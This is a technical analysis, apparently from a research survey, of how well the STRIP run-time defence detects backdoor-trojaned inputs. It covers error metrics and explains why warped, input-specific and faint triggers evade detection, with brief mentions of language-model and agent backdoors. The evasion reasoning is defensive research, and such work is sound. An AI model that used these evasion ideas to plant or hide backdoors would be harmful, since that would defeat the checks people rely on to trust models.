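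An overlap between clean and trojaned scores can be harmless. With a trigger that was 80% transparent, the lowest clean score was 0.0040 and the highest trojaned score was 0.0172. STRIP still caught every trojaned input at an FRR of 0.5%, because all of their scores were below the threshold of 0.153. The overlap came from clean inputs with very low scores, which were among the 0.5% the defender had already agreed to reject.

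### What a high AUROC can hide

Suppose that 10% of trojaned inputs have the same score distribution as clean inputs, and that the other 90% score lower than every clean input. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which most readers would take to mean that the test is very good. At an FRR of 1%, however, the test flags only 1% of the trojaned inputs that score like clean ones. The other 99% of them pass, so the FAR is 9.9%. Lowering the FRR hardly changes the FAR, and an attacker who finds out which inputs pass can keep using them.

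A second test with the same AUROC can behave quite differently. If its clean and trojaned scores follow normal curves of equal width, with means 2.33 standard deviations apart, its AUROC is also 0.95.

| Measure | One tenth of trojaned inputs look clean | Two overlapping normal curves |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FAR at 1% FRR | 9.9% | 50% |
| FAR at 5% FRR | 9.5% | 25% |
| FRR needed to catch 95% of trojaned inputs | 50% | 25% |

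The first test is much better for a defender who can tolerate few false alarms, and the second is better for one who must catch 95% of trojaned inputs. The AUROC does not show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject half of all legitimate inputs.

Two methods can have nearly equal AUROCs but very different areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend much more on the top of the ranking. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compared two ways of ranking training examples by suspicion when auditing training labels. On one task their AUROCs were 0.969 and 0.970, while their precision-recall areas were 0.494 and 0.786. On another task, the method with the slightly higher AUROC had a much lower precision-recall area.

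Some papers fix the detection rate and report the resulting false alarms. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives the FPR at a 95% TPR, but prefers the AUROC because it is difficult in practice to set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of trojaned samples. Setting that threshold does require trojaned samples, but a defender must still use some threshold, and the AUROC does not give the error rates at it. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports the FPR at a 100% TPR, where the least suspicious trojaned input in the test determines the threshold. The FAR at a fixed low FRR is more useful for a defender who sets the threshold from clean samples.

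### An AUROC below 0.5

A test that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the scores are informative but reversed, so trojaned inputs usually look less suspicious than clean ones. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.283 for STRIP against an attack on CIFAR-10 with input-specific triggers, and 0.249 on CIFAR-100. With the 9,000 trojaned and 10,000 clean images in their CIFAR-10 test, random scores would rarely give an AUROC more than 0.01 away from 0.5.

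Treating high entropy as suspicious would turn 0.283 into 0.717. The defender would need to know the attack to choose that rule, because it would also turn STRIP's 0.973 against another attack in the same experiments into 0.027. A rule that flags both extremes, like BackdoorBench's, avoids that choice but has to split its false alarms between them. With a total FRR of 1%, it might flag the lowest 0.5% and the highest 0.5% of clean scores, which makes it less sensitive to an ordinary trigger than a rule that flags only the lowest 1%.

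Scores can distinguish trojaned from clean inputs even when the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If half the trojaned inputs score below every clean input and the other half score above, the AUROC is 0.5, but a test that flags both extremes would separate the two groups perfectly.

### Scores that assume the best threshold

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

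An F1 score depends on the threshold, and Liu and colleagues define theirs as the highest F1 over all possible thresholds. Finding that maximum requires inputs labelled as clean or trojaned, and the defender has no trojaned ones. The score is therefore an upper limit on what the test could achieve if someone who knew the attack had tuned it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which judges whole models, likewise chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the models it was evaluating, though it also tried thresholds set from clean models alone.

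A detector can perform much worse when its threshold isn't chosen for each attack. Liu and colleagues' detector, TeCo, had an average F1 of about 0.94 with the best threshold for each attack. With one fixed threshold for everything, its average accuracy was about 0.79.

These two figures are probably comparable, because the reported F1 values appear to be accuracies. STRIP's lowest value on CIFAR-10 is 0.526. Flagging all 19,000 images, of which 9,000 are trojaned, gives a precision of 9,000/19,000 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.643, so the maximum F1 over all thresholds cannot be lower than that. Passing every image as clean gives an accuracy of 10,000/19,000, which rounds to 0.526. In two other results where the paper gives both F1 and accuracy, they agree to four digits. The paper may have used a common way of averaging F1 over both classes that makes it equal to accuracy.

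STRIP's AUROCs for three attacks on one CIFAR-10 model were 0.283, 0.364 and 0.395, but the summary figure is 0.526 for all three. The scores were reversed, with clean inputs tending to look more suspicious than trojaned ones, so the best one-sided threshold was one that flagged nothing. The summary figure therefore does not show how the three attacks differ.

F1 also depends on how common trojaned inputs are in the test. A detector with an FRR of 1% and a FAR of 0% has an F1 of 0.995 when half the inputs are trojaned, but only 0.02 at the same threshold when one input in 10,000 is trojaned.

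### Zero errors in a finite test

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 trojaned inputs for each trigger, and on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB none passed at the thresholds they set. If the true miss rate (FAR) is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 2,000 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so the result is compatible with a true FAR of up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, which is about 3% for 100 trojaned inputs.

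Error bars do not always reflect the uncertainty in a measured error rate of zero. Many papers compute them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and records how much the error rate varies. If the test results contain no errors, neither do the new samples, so the interval is a single point at zero.

The calculation also assumes independent inputs. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a slightly noisy copy of each test image to its evaluation sets to prevent detectors from overfitting the test images. This doubles the number of scores without doubling the evidence, because an image and its near-copy usually get similar scores. A larger test of one trigger on one model also does not reduce the uncertainty about other triggers and models, which is usually much greater.

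### Why most alarms may be false

A test with a low FRR can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all inputs are clean. Suppose one input in 10,000 is trojaned, the FRR is 1%, and the test catches every trojaned input. Out of a million inputs, it flags all 100 trojaned ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

Gao and colleagues expect trojaned inputs to be very rare compared with legitimate ones, which weakens their claim that a single detection is strong evidence of a trojaned model. In the example, an alarm raises the probability that an input is trojaned a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. This may justify a simple response such as asking for a second photograph, but a response that takes a guard's time would be wasted 99 times out of 100. If the model has no trojan, which the defender cannot rule out, every alarm is false.

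The FRR would have to be 0.01% for half the alarms to be genuine at this base rate. A ranked threshold needs at least 9,999 clean samples to guarantee that rate, and the normal fit for the MNIST model already fails at rates below 0.4%.

A cluster of alarms in one predicted class can come from trojaned inputs, which go to the target class, but it can also come from false alarms. Guo and colleagues' test, which brightens an image and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, gave clean images of some classes much more suspicious scores than clean images of other classes. When they had clean samples from every class, they adjusted each score for the class the model predicted. Without such an adjustment, an overall FRR of 1% could mean almost no false alarms for most classes and many for one.

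### Trojaned inputs that fail to fool the model

Some inputs carry the trigger but are still classified correctly. Accepting them does no immediate harm, and they tend to score like clean inputs because the trigger is not controlling the prediction. Whether researchers count them as misses can change the false acceptance rate (FAR) considerably.

Gao and colleagues report the FAR for one speech model both with and without failed attacks. At an FRR of 3%, 5.30% of all trojaned recordings passed the test. The FAR fell to 3.55% when they excluded recordings that had not produced the target class. The trigger failed on 1.64% of inputs, so failed attacks account for nearly all of the difference. Every corrected figure for this model is a whole number of recordings divided by 2,000, which suggests that Gao and colleagues removed failed attacks from the misses but left them in the total. If so,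 the corrected FAR is the share of all trojaned recordings that both produce the target class and pass the test.

The effect is much larger for weak triggers. For one of two triggers aimed at the same spoken word, the uncorrected FAR ranged from 6.95% at an FRR of 5% to 17.65% at 0.5%. Gao and colleagues explain that only five of the 2,000 trojaned recordings kept their effect. If that were literally true, the other 1,995 should have scored like clean recordings, and about 95% of them should have passed at a 5% FRR, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 6.95%. More likely, five recordings both fooled the model and passed. The corrected FAR would then be 0.25%, about one-seventieth of the uncorrected figure at a 0.5% FRR.

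Trojaned inputs on which the attack fails can contribute to the FAR, but by no more than the attack's failure rate. On a publicly released trojaned image model, for instance, the attack succeeded on 97.44% of trojaned inputs, and the FAR was 7.30% at an FRR of 3%. Even if every failed attack passed the test, they would account for only 2.56 percentage points of the FAR, so at least 4.7% of trojaned inputs triggered the backdoor and escaped detection.

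The AUROC also depends on whether failed attacks are counted. Guo and colleagues trained a model with so few poisoned examples that the attack success rate was under 70%. Their test had an AUROC above 0.95 for successful attacks alone and above 0.8 for all trojaned inputs. If 30% of the trojaned inputs score like clean ones and the rest have an AUROC of 0.95, the combined AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, which is almost the same drop.

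Whether to count failed attacks depends on the purpose of the test. Excluding them makes sense when measuring how much harm gets past the filter, but all attacks should count when measuring how reliably a defender would notice someone trying a trigger. Kou and colleagues count only steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action, which removed 142 of 1,000 triggered steps for one of their attacks. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test has 9,000 trojaned images and 10,000 clean ones, which fits a related exclusion of the tenth of the images already in the target class. FARs from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state their counting rule and the attack success rate.

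## The assumptions about triggers, and results on images when they hold

STRIP can separate trojaned inputs from clean ones only if three premises hold:

1. The trigger survives the perturbation, so the model still responds to it in most of the blended copies.
2. A surviving trigger decides the prediction, whatever else the copy contains.
3. A clean input loses its confident prediction under the same perturbation.

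If perturbation weakens the trigger, or the trigger survives but doesn't determine the prediction, the model becomes as uncertain about a trojaned input as about a clean one, so the test falsely accepts it. If clean inputs keep their confident predictions under perturbation, they score as low as trojaned ones. A threshold fixed in advance would then produce false alarms. STRIP sets its threshold from clean scores, so the threshold drops with them. This keeps the false rejection rate (FRR) near its target but lets trojaned inputs pass.

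The false acceptance rate (FAR) can therefore be high if any of the three premises fails. The defender can check how clean inputs behave, but needs the trigger to check whether it survives and dominates.

### Strong enough for clean inputs, weak enough for triggers

A stronger perturbation changes the network's outputs more on clean inputs, but it also does more damage to the trigger. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, trained a network to respond to a white 5-by-5-pixel square, added random noise to 1,000 clean and 1,000 trojaned images, and measured how much the outputs of the network's neurons changed. With faint noise, the outputs changed slightly less for trojaned images than for clean ones. With noise strong enough to wipe out the picture, they changed more for trojaned images, probably because the noise had destroyed the pattern that was fixing the outputs. Because the experiment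 used noise instead of blending, it does not show which blending weights are too strong for STRIP.

*When the World Lies* (2026) found that a patch trigger survived blending but an additive trigger, a pattern added to the image instead of pasted over part of it, did not. The tests used latent world models, which compress images into an internal representation and predict how it will change so that a planner can choose actions. The researchers blended each incoming image with eight clean frames and measured how similar the planner's chosen actions were across the blends. This score captures disagreement between blends, which STRIP's averaged entropy leaves out. The AUROC was 1.00 for the patch but 0.72 for the additive trigger, because the additive trigger's effect on the chosen action was not consistent across blends. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) likewise found that inputs with strong triggers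 had clearly lower entropy than clean inputs, while the entropy of inputs with weakened triggers overlapped with that of clean inputs.

A source-specific trigger violates the second premise because it works only on images from classes the attacker selected. Blending such an image with one from another class can stop the trigger from working even though it is still visible. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for STRIP against source-specific triggers on CIFAR-10. In models that label every pixel, a trigger may control only part of the output, which could be one reason the STRIP adaptation in *Poisoning the Pixels* was ineffective.

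### The main tests of 2019

Gao and colleagues chose triggers for which all three premises were likely to hold. Their main tests covered five trojaned models, one for each combination of dataset and trigger in the table below. The heart trigger was as large as the digit image. For each model, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 trojaned images, with 100 blends per image.

| Dataset | Trigger | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
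|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 1.1% | 1.85% | Not reported |
| MNIST | Heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an FRR of 1%, the average FAR over the five models is 0.37%. The claim in the paper's abstract of an FAR below 1% is therefore correct as an average, but the FAR for the square trigger is not below 1%.

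A FAR of 1.85% means that 37 of the 2,000 digits with the square passed the test. The trigger failed to produce the target class on only 0.14% of trojaned digits, or about three in 2,000. Failed attacks can therefore explain only a few of the 37 misses, and the trigger must have worked on most of these digits.

On CIFAR-10 with the small pattern, every trojaned image scored below a hundred-millionth of a bit, while the lowest score for a clean image was 0.029 bits. The network was therefore almost completely certain of its prediction for every blend of every trojaned image.

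### How often the trigger has to survive

A trigger does not have to work in every blend for STRIP to catch it. Suppose it decides the prediction in a share s of the blends, where the entropy is close to zero, and has no effect in the rest, where the entropy is that of a typical clean image. If μ is the average clean score, then

score of the trojaned input ≈ (1 − s) × μ.

STRIP flags the input when this is at or below the threshold, which requires

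s ≥ 1 − threshold / μ.

The means and thresholds that Gao and colleagues report for an FRR of 1% give the following minimum survival rates.

| Model | Average clean score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Share of blends in which the trigger must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 87% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 88% |
| GTSRB, small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 71% |
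| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 66% |

The trigger can fail in more than a quarter of the blends on CIFAR-10, but only about one in eight on MNIST, before STRIP misses a typical trojaned image. The MNIST limit is lower because clean images have low scores there, which push the threshold close to zero. An equally reliable trigger will therefore escape detection more often on MNIST.

The calculation applies to a typical image. If an image's blends have unusually high entropy without the trigger, each blend in which the trigger fails adds more to the score, so the trigger has to work in a larger share of blends for STRIP to detect it.

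### Shallow and deep networks

Detection also improved when Gao and colleagues used deeper networks. They repeated the test of the square trigger on MNIST with an eight-layer network in place of the original, which had two convolutional and two dense layers. The FAR at an FRR of 1% fell from 1.85% to 0%, and at 0.5% it was 0.03%. (One miss in 2,000 would be 0.05%, so this last figure must come from a larger test or contain an error.)

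On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed some trojaned images when the large pattern was planted in a shallower network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. The attack succeeded on about 99% of trojaned images. STRIP's FAR was 0.45% at an FRR of 2%, 0.6% at 1% and 0.9% at 0.5%, compared with zero at every setting for the eight-layer network.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons. A network with more parameters may memorise the trigger more firmly, so the trigger still works in more of the blended images. It may also learn the clean classes more precisely, so blending disturbs its predictions more. Their results do not separate these effects from each other or from the effect of accuracy. The shallow network classified only about 70% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 87% for the deeper one.

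Some of the shallow network's misses were harmless. Gao and colleagues looked at ten trojaned images that had passed the test. Six no longer produced the target class, "horse", and the network classified three of those correctly. The other four images still produced "horse", so the attack succeeded undetected.

### Faint, large and multiple triggers

Attackers can make a trigger fainter to hide it from people. To test whether this also hides it from STRIP, Gao and colleagues made the small CIFAR-10 pattern between 50% and 90% transparent and trained a separate model at each level. They set the FRR to 0.5%.

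| Transparency | Attack success rate | Highest trojaned score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.000004 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | Below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.146 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.622 | 0.225 | 0.10% |

At 90% transparency, the pattern is almost invisible and contributes only a tenth of the brightness of each pixel it covers. If the blend gives both images a weight of 0.5, the pattern's contribution falls to a twentieth. The trigger still dominated the network's predictions on nearly every trojaned image because the network had learned from poisoned examples with an equally faint pattern. STRIP depends on how strongly the model responds to the trigger, and the trigger's visibility to a person is a poor guide to that response.

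At 90%, STRIP missed 0.10% of trojaned images and the attack itself failed on 0.07%, so up to about two-thirds of the misses may have been harmless. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker who makes the trigger harder to detect must accept a lower success rate. In this test, the success rate fell by only 0.07 percentage points, and the drop in detection was similarly small.

Gao and colleagues tested large triggers by blending the Hello Kitty picture over the entire image at 70% transparency. The attack succeeded on 99.98% of images, and STRIP made no errors, but the highest trojaned score was only about a thousandth of a bit below the lowest clean score. The trojaned scores were as low as the assumptions predict. The gap was narrow because the model's prediction for at least one clean image stayed almost certain when that image was blended with others. They report the lowest clean score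 for eight CIFAR-10 models, and it ranged from 0.0035 to 0.092 bits even though the models shared one architecture.

Large triggers cause more trouble for defences that have to find or rebuild the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, than for STRIP, which does not need to know the trigger's location or size. SentiNet, another run-time check, cuts out the region that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the trigger fills the picture, the pasted region covers most of the other images.

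Gao and colleagues also planted ten triggers, shaped like the digits 0 to 9, in a single CIFAR-10 model. In one version, each trigger had its own target class. STRIP separated clean from trojaned inputs perfectly for most classes, and its worst FAR was 0.1%, for "airplane", at an FRR of 0.5%. In the other version, all ten triggers led to the same class, and STRIP made no errors with any of them. Neural Cleanse has difficulty when many classes are targets, because it relies on one class standing out from the rest. STRIP examines one input at a time, so its result depends only on whether the trigger on that input dominates its blends.

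### Later measurements by other groups

Recent papers that use STRIP as a baseline report weaker results, including on simple fixed triggers. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 defences on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class had more training images than each of the other nine. Every attack on their 18-layer network, PreActResNet18, succeeded on more than 90% of trojaned images. The table gives STRIP's results for four triggers when the large class was 2 times and 100 times the size of each other class. "Blended" triggers mix a second picture faintly into the whole image, and SIG adds faint stripes.

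| Trigger | Caught, ratio 2 | False alarms, ratio 2 | Caught, ratio 100 | False alarms, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90.2% | 18.9% | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Blended | 77.8% | 26.3% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| SIG | 88.6% | 30.7% | 42.2% | 31.1% |
| Trojan | 20.7% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 17.4% |

Even with the milder imbalance, STRIP missed about 10% of images with the BadNets patch while flagging 19% of clean ones. It would have missed at least as many at the 1% FRR that Gao and colleagues used. Such high false alarm rates also suggest that the threshold did not suit the clean test images.

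Lin and colleagues screened training data rather than detecting trojaned inputs at run time, which may explain part of the gap. They trained a preliminary model on the suspicious dataset and then tested the images in that same dataset. The model had therefore already seen the clean images, and may have been more confident about blends of them than about blends of new images.

Severe class imbalance could weaken the third premise. A model trained on a hundred times as many examples of one class as of the others tends to predict that class when the input is ambiguous, so it may give a confident answer for blends of clean images. In these experiments the common class was also the attacker's target, which makes clean and trojaned inputs even harder to tell apart. Lin and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that many of the defences do worse because the common class dominates the statistics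 they use.

The most surprising result is that STRIP caught only a fifth of the inputs with the trigger labelled "Trojan". That name usually refers to a 2018 attack whose trigger is a fixed pattern optimised to activate particular neurons. If Lin and colleagues used that attack, their result contrasts with that of Gao and colleagues, who used STRIP to detect every CIFAR-10 input with the same type of trigger.

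Pu and colleagues report STRIP's F1 scores on the ResNet-34 architecture. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.988 for BadNets, 0.742 for a blended trigger, 0.645 for SIG and 0.685 for ReFool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass. All four scores were slightly lower on GTSRB. If half the test images carried a trigger, a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than STRIP's score for SIG.

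Assuming equal numbers of clean and trojaned images, the rates that Lin and colleagues report for the milder imbalance convert to F1 scores of 0.86 for BadNets, 0.76 for the blended trigger and 0.81 for SIG. The two papers' scores are close for blended triggers but differ considerably for the BadNets patch and the SIG stripes.

Two papers from 2023 allow a closer comparison because both report AUROCs. Guo and colleagues tested STRIP against BadNets and two variants of a patch trigger, the label-consistent attack and the physical attack. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack that poisons only images from the target class. In the physical attack, the trigger's position and appearance can change between training and use. Liu and colleagues tested STRIP against BadNets, a blended trigger and a low-frequency trigger, which is a smooth pattern that leaves few traces in an image's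 fine detail. Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200 both contain photographs in 200 classes.

| Source | Dataset | Network | BadNets | Blended | Low-frequency | Label-consistent | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.989 | – | – | 0.941 | 0.971 |
| Guo and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.959 | – | – | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Guo and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 0.941 | – | – | 0.908 | 0.941 |
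| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.973 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | MobileViT | 0.736 | 0.533 | 0.912 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 0.860 | 0.769 | 0.955 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | MobileViT | 0.847 | 0.800 | 0.940 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | GTSRB | PreActResNet18 | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.991 | – | – |
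| Liu and colleagues | GTSRB | MobileViT | 0.947 | 0.875 | 0.962 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet18 | 0.852 | 0.949 | 0.995 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | MobileViT | 0.737 | 0.872 | 0.991 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet200 | WideResNet101-2 | 0.921 | 0.959 | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet200 | Swin Transformer | 0.992 | 0.939 | – | – | – |

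For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found almost perfect separation between trojaned and clean images, while Liu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.736. With PreActResNet18, even the threshold that worked best on the test images missed 37% of trojaned images and flagged 15% of clean ones. On GTSRB, Liu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.947 for the patch, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported no errors.

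A fixed trigger can also be too fragile for STRIP to detect. Guo and colleagues tested an attack called TUAP, whose trigger is a single faint pattern over the whole image, computed to push any image towards the target class. STRIP's AUROC was 0.671 on CIFAR-10 and 0.638 on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-34, and 0.576 on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-19. The pattern is input-agnostic and the attack succeeded on more than 97% of images, so STRIP most likely did poorly because the trigger stopped working once images were blended. A trigger can therefore have a high success rate on unblended images without satisfying the first premise.

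STRIP's results on warped and input-specific triggers such as WaNet and ISSBA were generally worse still.

### Why the evaluations disagree

The choice of network matters, but probably does not account for the whole difference on CIFAR-10. When Liu and colleagues changed the network and kept the dataset, the AUROC for BadNets rose or fell by 0.01 to 0.12. They concluded that the dataset and network influence STRIP's performance. However, their result with PreActResNet18 differs by 0.20 from Guo and colleagues' result with ResNet-34, although the two networks have closely related designs. When Guo and colleagues switched from ResNet-34 to VGG-19, a much less similar network, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell by only 0.02.

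The poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the difference in AUROC. A model trained on more poisoned examples should respond more strongly to the trigger, which should help STRIP. But Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, while Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% and obtained higher AUROCs. Gao and colleagues poisoned only about 1% in their MNIST example.

Failed attacks explain little of it either. With PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack succeeded on 95% of trojaned images in Liu and colleagues' test. If the other 5% scored like clean images and STRIP separated the rest perfectly from clean images, the AUROC would be 0.975, far above the 0.790 they measured. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of images with both networks, but the AUROCs were only 0.852 and 0.737.

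Random variation in the blends is also too small. Liu and colleagues repeated four of their STRIP tests, on other attacks, with new random seeds, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.04.

The training procedure could matter. Networks often train on randomly altered copies of their images, and a network that has seen altered triggers may respond to them differently. Guo and colleagues used extra alterations only for the physical attack, where STRIP's AUROC was 0.971, against 0.989 for BadNets, so the extra alterations did not greatly harm detection in their experiments. Liu and colleagues took their training settings from BackdoorBench, and these may differ in other ways.

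That leaves the details of the trigger and of STRIP itself. The name "BadNets" covers patches of different sizes, colours and positions. Guo and colleagues used a square of 4 by 4 random pixels, which may survive blending better or worse than a plain white one. Both groups followed the published STRIP code, and Liu and colleagues also drew on a second implementation. Their version reached 0.973 against the low-frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network that gave 0.790 for the patch, so a broken implementation alone does not explain the lower score. Their blends plausibly damaged the patch more than the smooth low-frequency pattern. However, each trigger had its own trained model, so the clean scores may have differed too.

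A small difference in how images are prepared can stop a trigger from working. Kou and colleagues once collected test screenshots without resizing them as they had when training their trojaned agent. The agent did not respond to the blended trigger in any of the 1,000 steps that contained it, and its success rate on clean steps was 60%, compared with 90% in an earlier evaluation on resized screenshots. They noticed the mistake and drew no conclusion about detection from that run. A smaller mismatch, such as blending in the trigger after the software rescales pixel values instead of before, could weaken the trigger and be harder to notice.

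Researchers could narrow down the cause of a poor AUROC by counting how many blends of each trojaned image the model still assigns to the target class. A low count would mean that the trigger was not surviving the blending or not dominating the prediction, so the likely cause would be the blending weights or the trigger itself. If the count was high, the more likely cause would be clean images that keep confident predictions when blended, which a different network or dataset might fix.

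## Why the test fails on warped, input-specific and distributed triggers

A trojaned image gets past STRIP when blending damages the trigger or separates it from something it depends on. Gao and colleagues designed the test for input-agnostic triggers, most of which are fixed patterns added to an image or pasted over part of it. Later attacks warp the whole image, compute a new pattern for each image, or work only on images from certain classes, and the arithmetic of blending largely explains why STRIP misses them.

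### A fixed pattern survives blending

Suppose the attacker adds the same pattern d to every image, so that the trojaned version of x is x + d. STRIP blends this with a held-out image t, using the weights a and b:

a(x + d) + bt = (ax + bt) + ad.

The right-hand side is the blend that a clean x would have produced, plus the trigger pattern scaled by a. The term ad does not depend on x or t, so every perturbed copy contains the same scaled pattern. If the network still responds to the pattern at that strength, it predicts the target class for every copy.

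In real images, software caps pixel values, so the pattern loses contrast wherever the blend is already white or black. A patch also replaces the pixels beneath it instead of adding to them, so the blend inside the patch is ap + bt, where p is the patch and t is the held-out image. The held-out image therefore shows faintly over the trigger, but all the copies still share the component ap.

Blending with a = 0.5 preserves the pattern's shape but halves its strength, and whether the weakened pattern is enough to activate the trojan depends on what the network learned. It often was not enough for TUAP, the faint full-image pattern that Guo and colleagues tested, and STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.671. But STRIP missed only 0.10% of the images that carried Gao and colleagues' 90% transparent patch, which was also very faint. Liu and colleagues list STRIP as unsuited to invisible triggers in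 general, so their classification is too broad.

Part of the difference may come from how the attacker labelled the poisoned images. Gao and colleagues gave theirs wrong labels, so the network had to learn the trigger to predict them. TUAP's poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the network can rely partly on their genuine content. Labelling cannot explain the whole difference, because the label-consistent attack also keeps correct labels, and STRIP's AUROC against it was 0.941 in the same experiments. That attack uses a patch, which may withstand blending better than a faint pattern.

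### A warp has no fixed pattern

WaNet, a 2021 attack, uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, as if the image were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched a little in places. The warp moves pixels the same way in every image, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on what the image shows.

The simplest warp is a shift by one pixel. The table shows this shift applied to three rows of six pixels, where 0 is black and 8 is light grey.

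| Original row | After a shift to the right | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 8 8 8 | 0 0 0 0 8 8 | 0 0 0 −8 0 0 |
| 0 8 8 8 8 8 | 0 0 8 8 8 8 | 0 −8 0 0 0 0 |
| 8 8 8 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 8 8 8 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

Shifting a row changes it only where it has an edge, and a row without edges stays the same, so no single pattern d turns every clean row into its shifted version.

If W(x) is the warped version of x, the blend is

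aW(x) + bt = (ax + bt) + a(W(x) − x).

The last term takes the place of ad. It is the same in every copy within a single STRIP test, because x is the same. But each poisoned training image produced a different pattern, so instead of learning this particular one, the network had to learn what warped pictures look like in general, such as having edges displaced in a characteristic way.

The blend is not such a picture. A blend that was warped throughout would be

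W(ax + bt) = aW(x) + bW(t),

whereas STRIP's blend contains t in place of W(t). It consists of one warped picture and one ordinary picture on top of each other. With equal weights, half of the content points to a trojaned input and the other half to a clean one.

The warp defeats STRIP because it is not additive. Calling it non-linear is imprecise, since a fixed warp is linear in the pixel values. Each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones, which is why the last equation holds. This linearity even helps some other tests, because brightening a warped picture gives the same result as warping a brighter picture, so the trigger stays intact as long as no pixels reach the maximum value.

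The unwarped second picture is probably only part of the reason the test fails on warped triggers. Guo and colleagues tried a version of their own detector that adds random noise to the input and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.939 for the BadNets patch but 0.497 for WaNet. Because noise adds no second picture, this result suggests that the warp itself is fragile. Guo and colleagues suspect that networks respond less robustly to invisible triggers that cover the full image.

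An attacker of an audio model can likewise add a tone to a recording or make the whole recording echo as it would in a particular room. The echo, like the warp, changes each recording differently. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *STEP* that tests that, like STRIP, depend on unusually robust triggers fail on triggers that transform the whole recording. In language models, the trigger need not be a pattern at all. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input, and STRIP detects this trigger only when the text it mixes in makes the input long enough to set off the trojan.

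### Triggers matched to one image

Some attackers use a program that computes a new pattern g(x) for each image x. The blend is then

a(x + g(x)) + bt = (ax + bt) + ag(x).

Here too, every copy contains the pattern, scaled by a. Whether the pattern still works depends on what the network learned to detect. The network may respond only when the pattern matches the picture that carries it. The pattern computed for x then no longer fits, because the picture is now the blend ax + bt, whose matching pattern would be g(ax + bt).

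Alternatively, the network may have learned a feature that all the computed patterns share, such as a typical colour or texture. In that case, a pattern made for one image also works on others, and blending does not introduce a mismatch. STRIP can then detect the trigger as usual if it is strong enough. The term "input-specific" describes how the attacker makes the trigger, not what the network has learned. Researchers can test what it has learned by moving one image's trigger to another image and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

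Training can push the network towards requiring an exact match to the trigger. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detector that examines a network's internal activity, describes "noise modes" that some attackers add to training to evade detection. Its examples are WaNet and the input-aware attack, which computes a visible pattern for each image. Broadly, such training discourages the network from responding to near matches, and blending leaves the trigger a near match at best.

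The ISSBA attack, also called SSBA, instead uses a neural network to hide a message in each image through small pixel changes, a technique called steganography. The changes depend on the image and are hard to see. Blending in a second image at comparable brightness can disturb the hidden message even if the trojaned network doesn't require an exact match, so the trigger may fail in blends simply because it is fragile. The attack also needs no control over training, and Guo and colleagues describe it as the first to use input-specific triggers through poisoned data alone.

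### Two meanings of "distributed"

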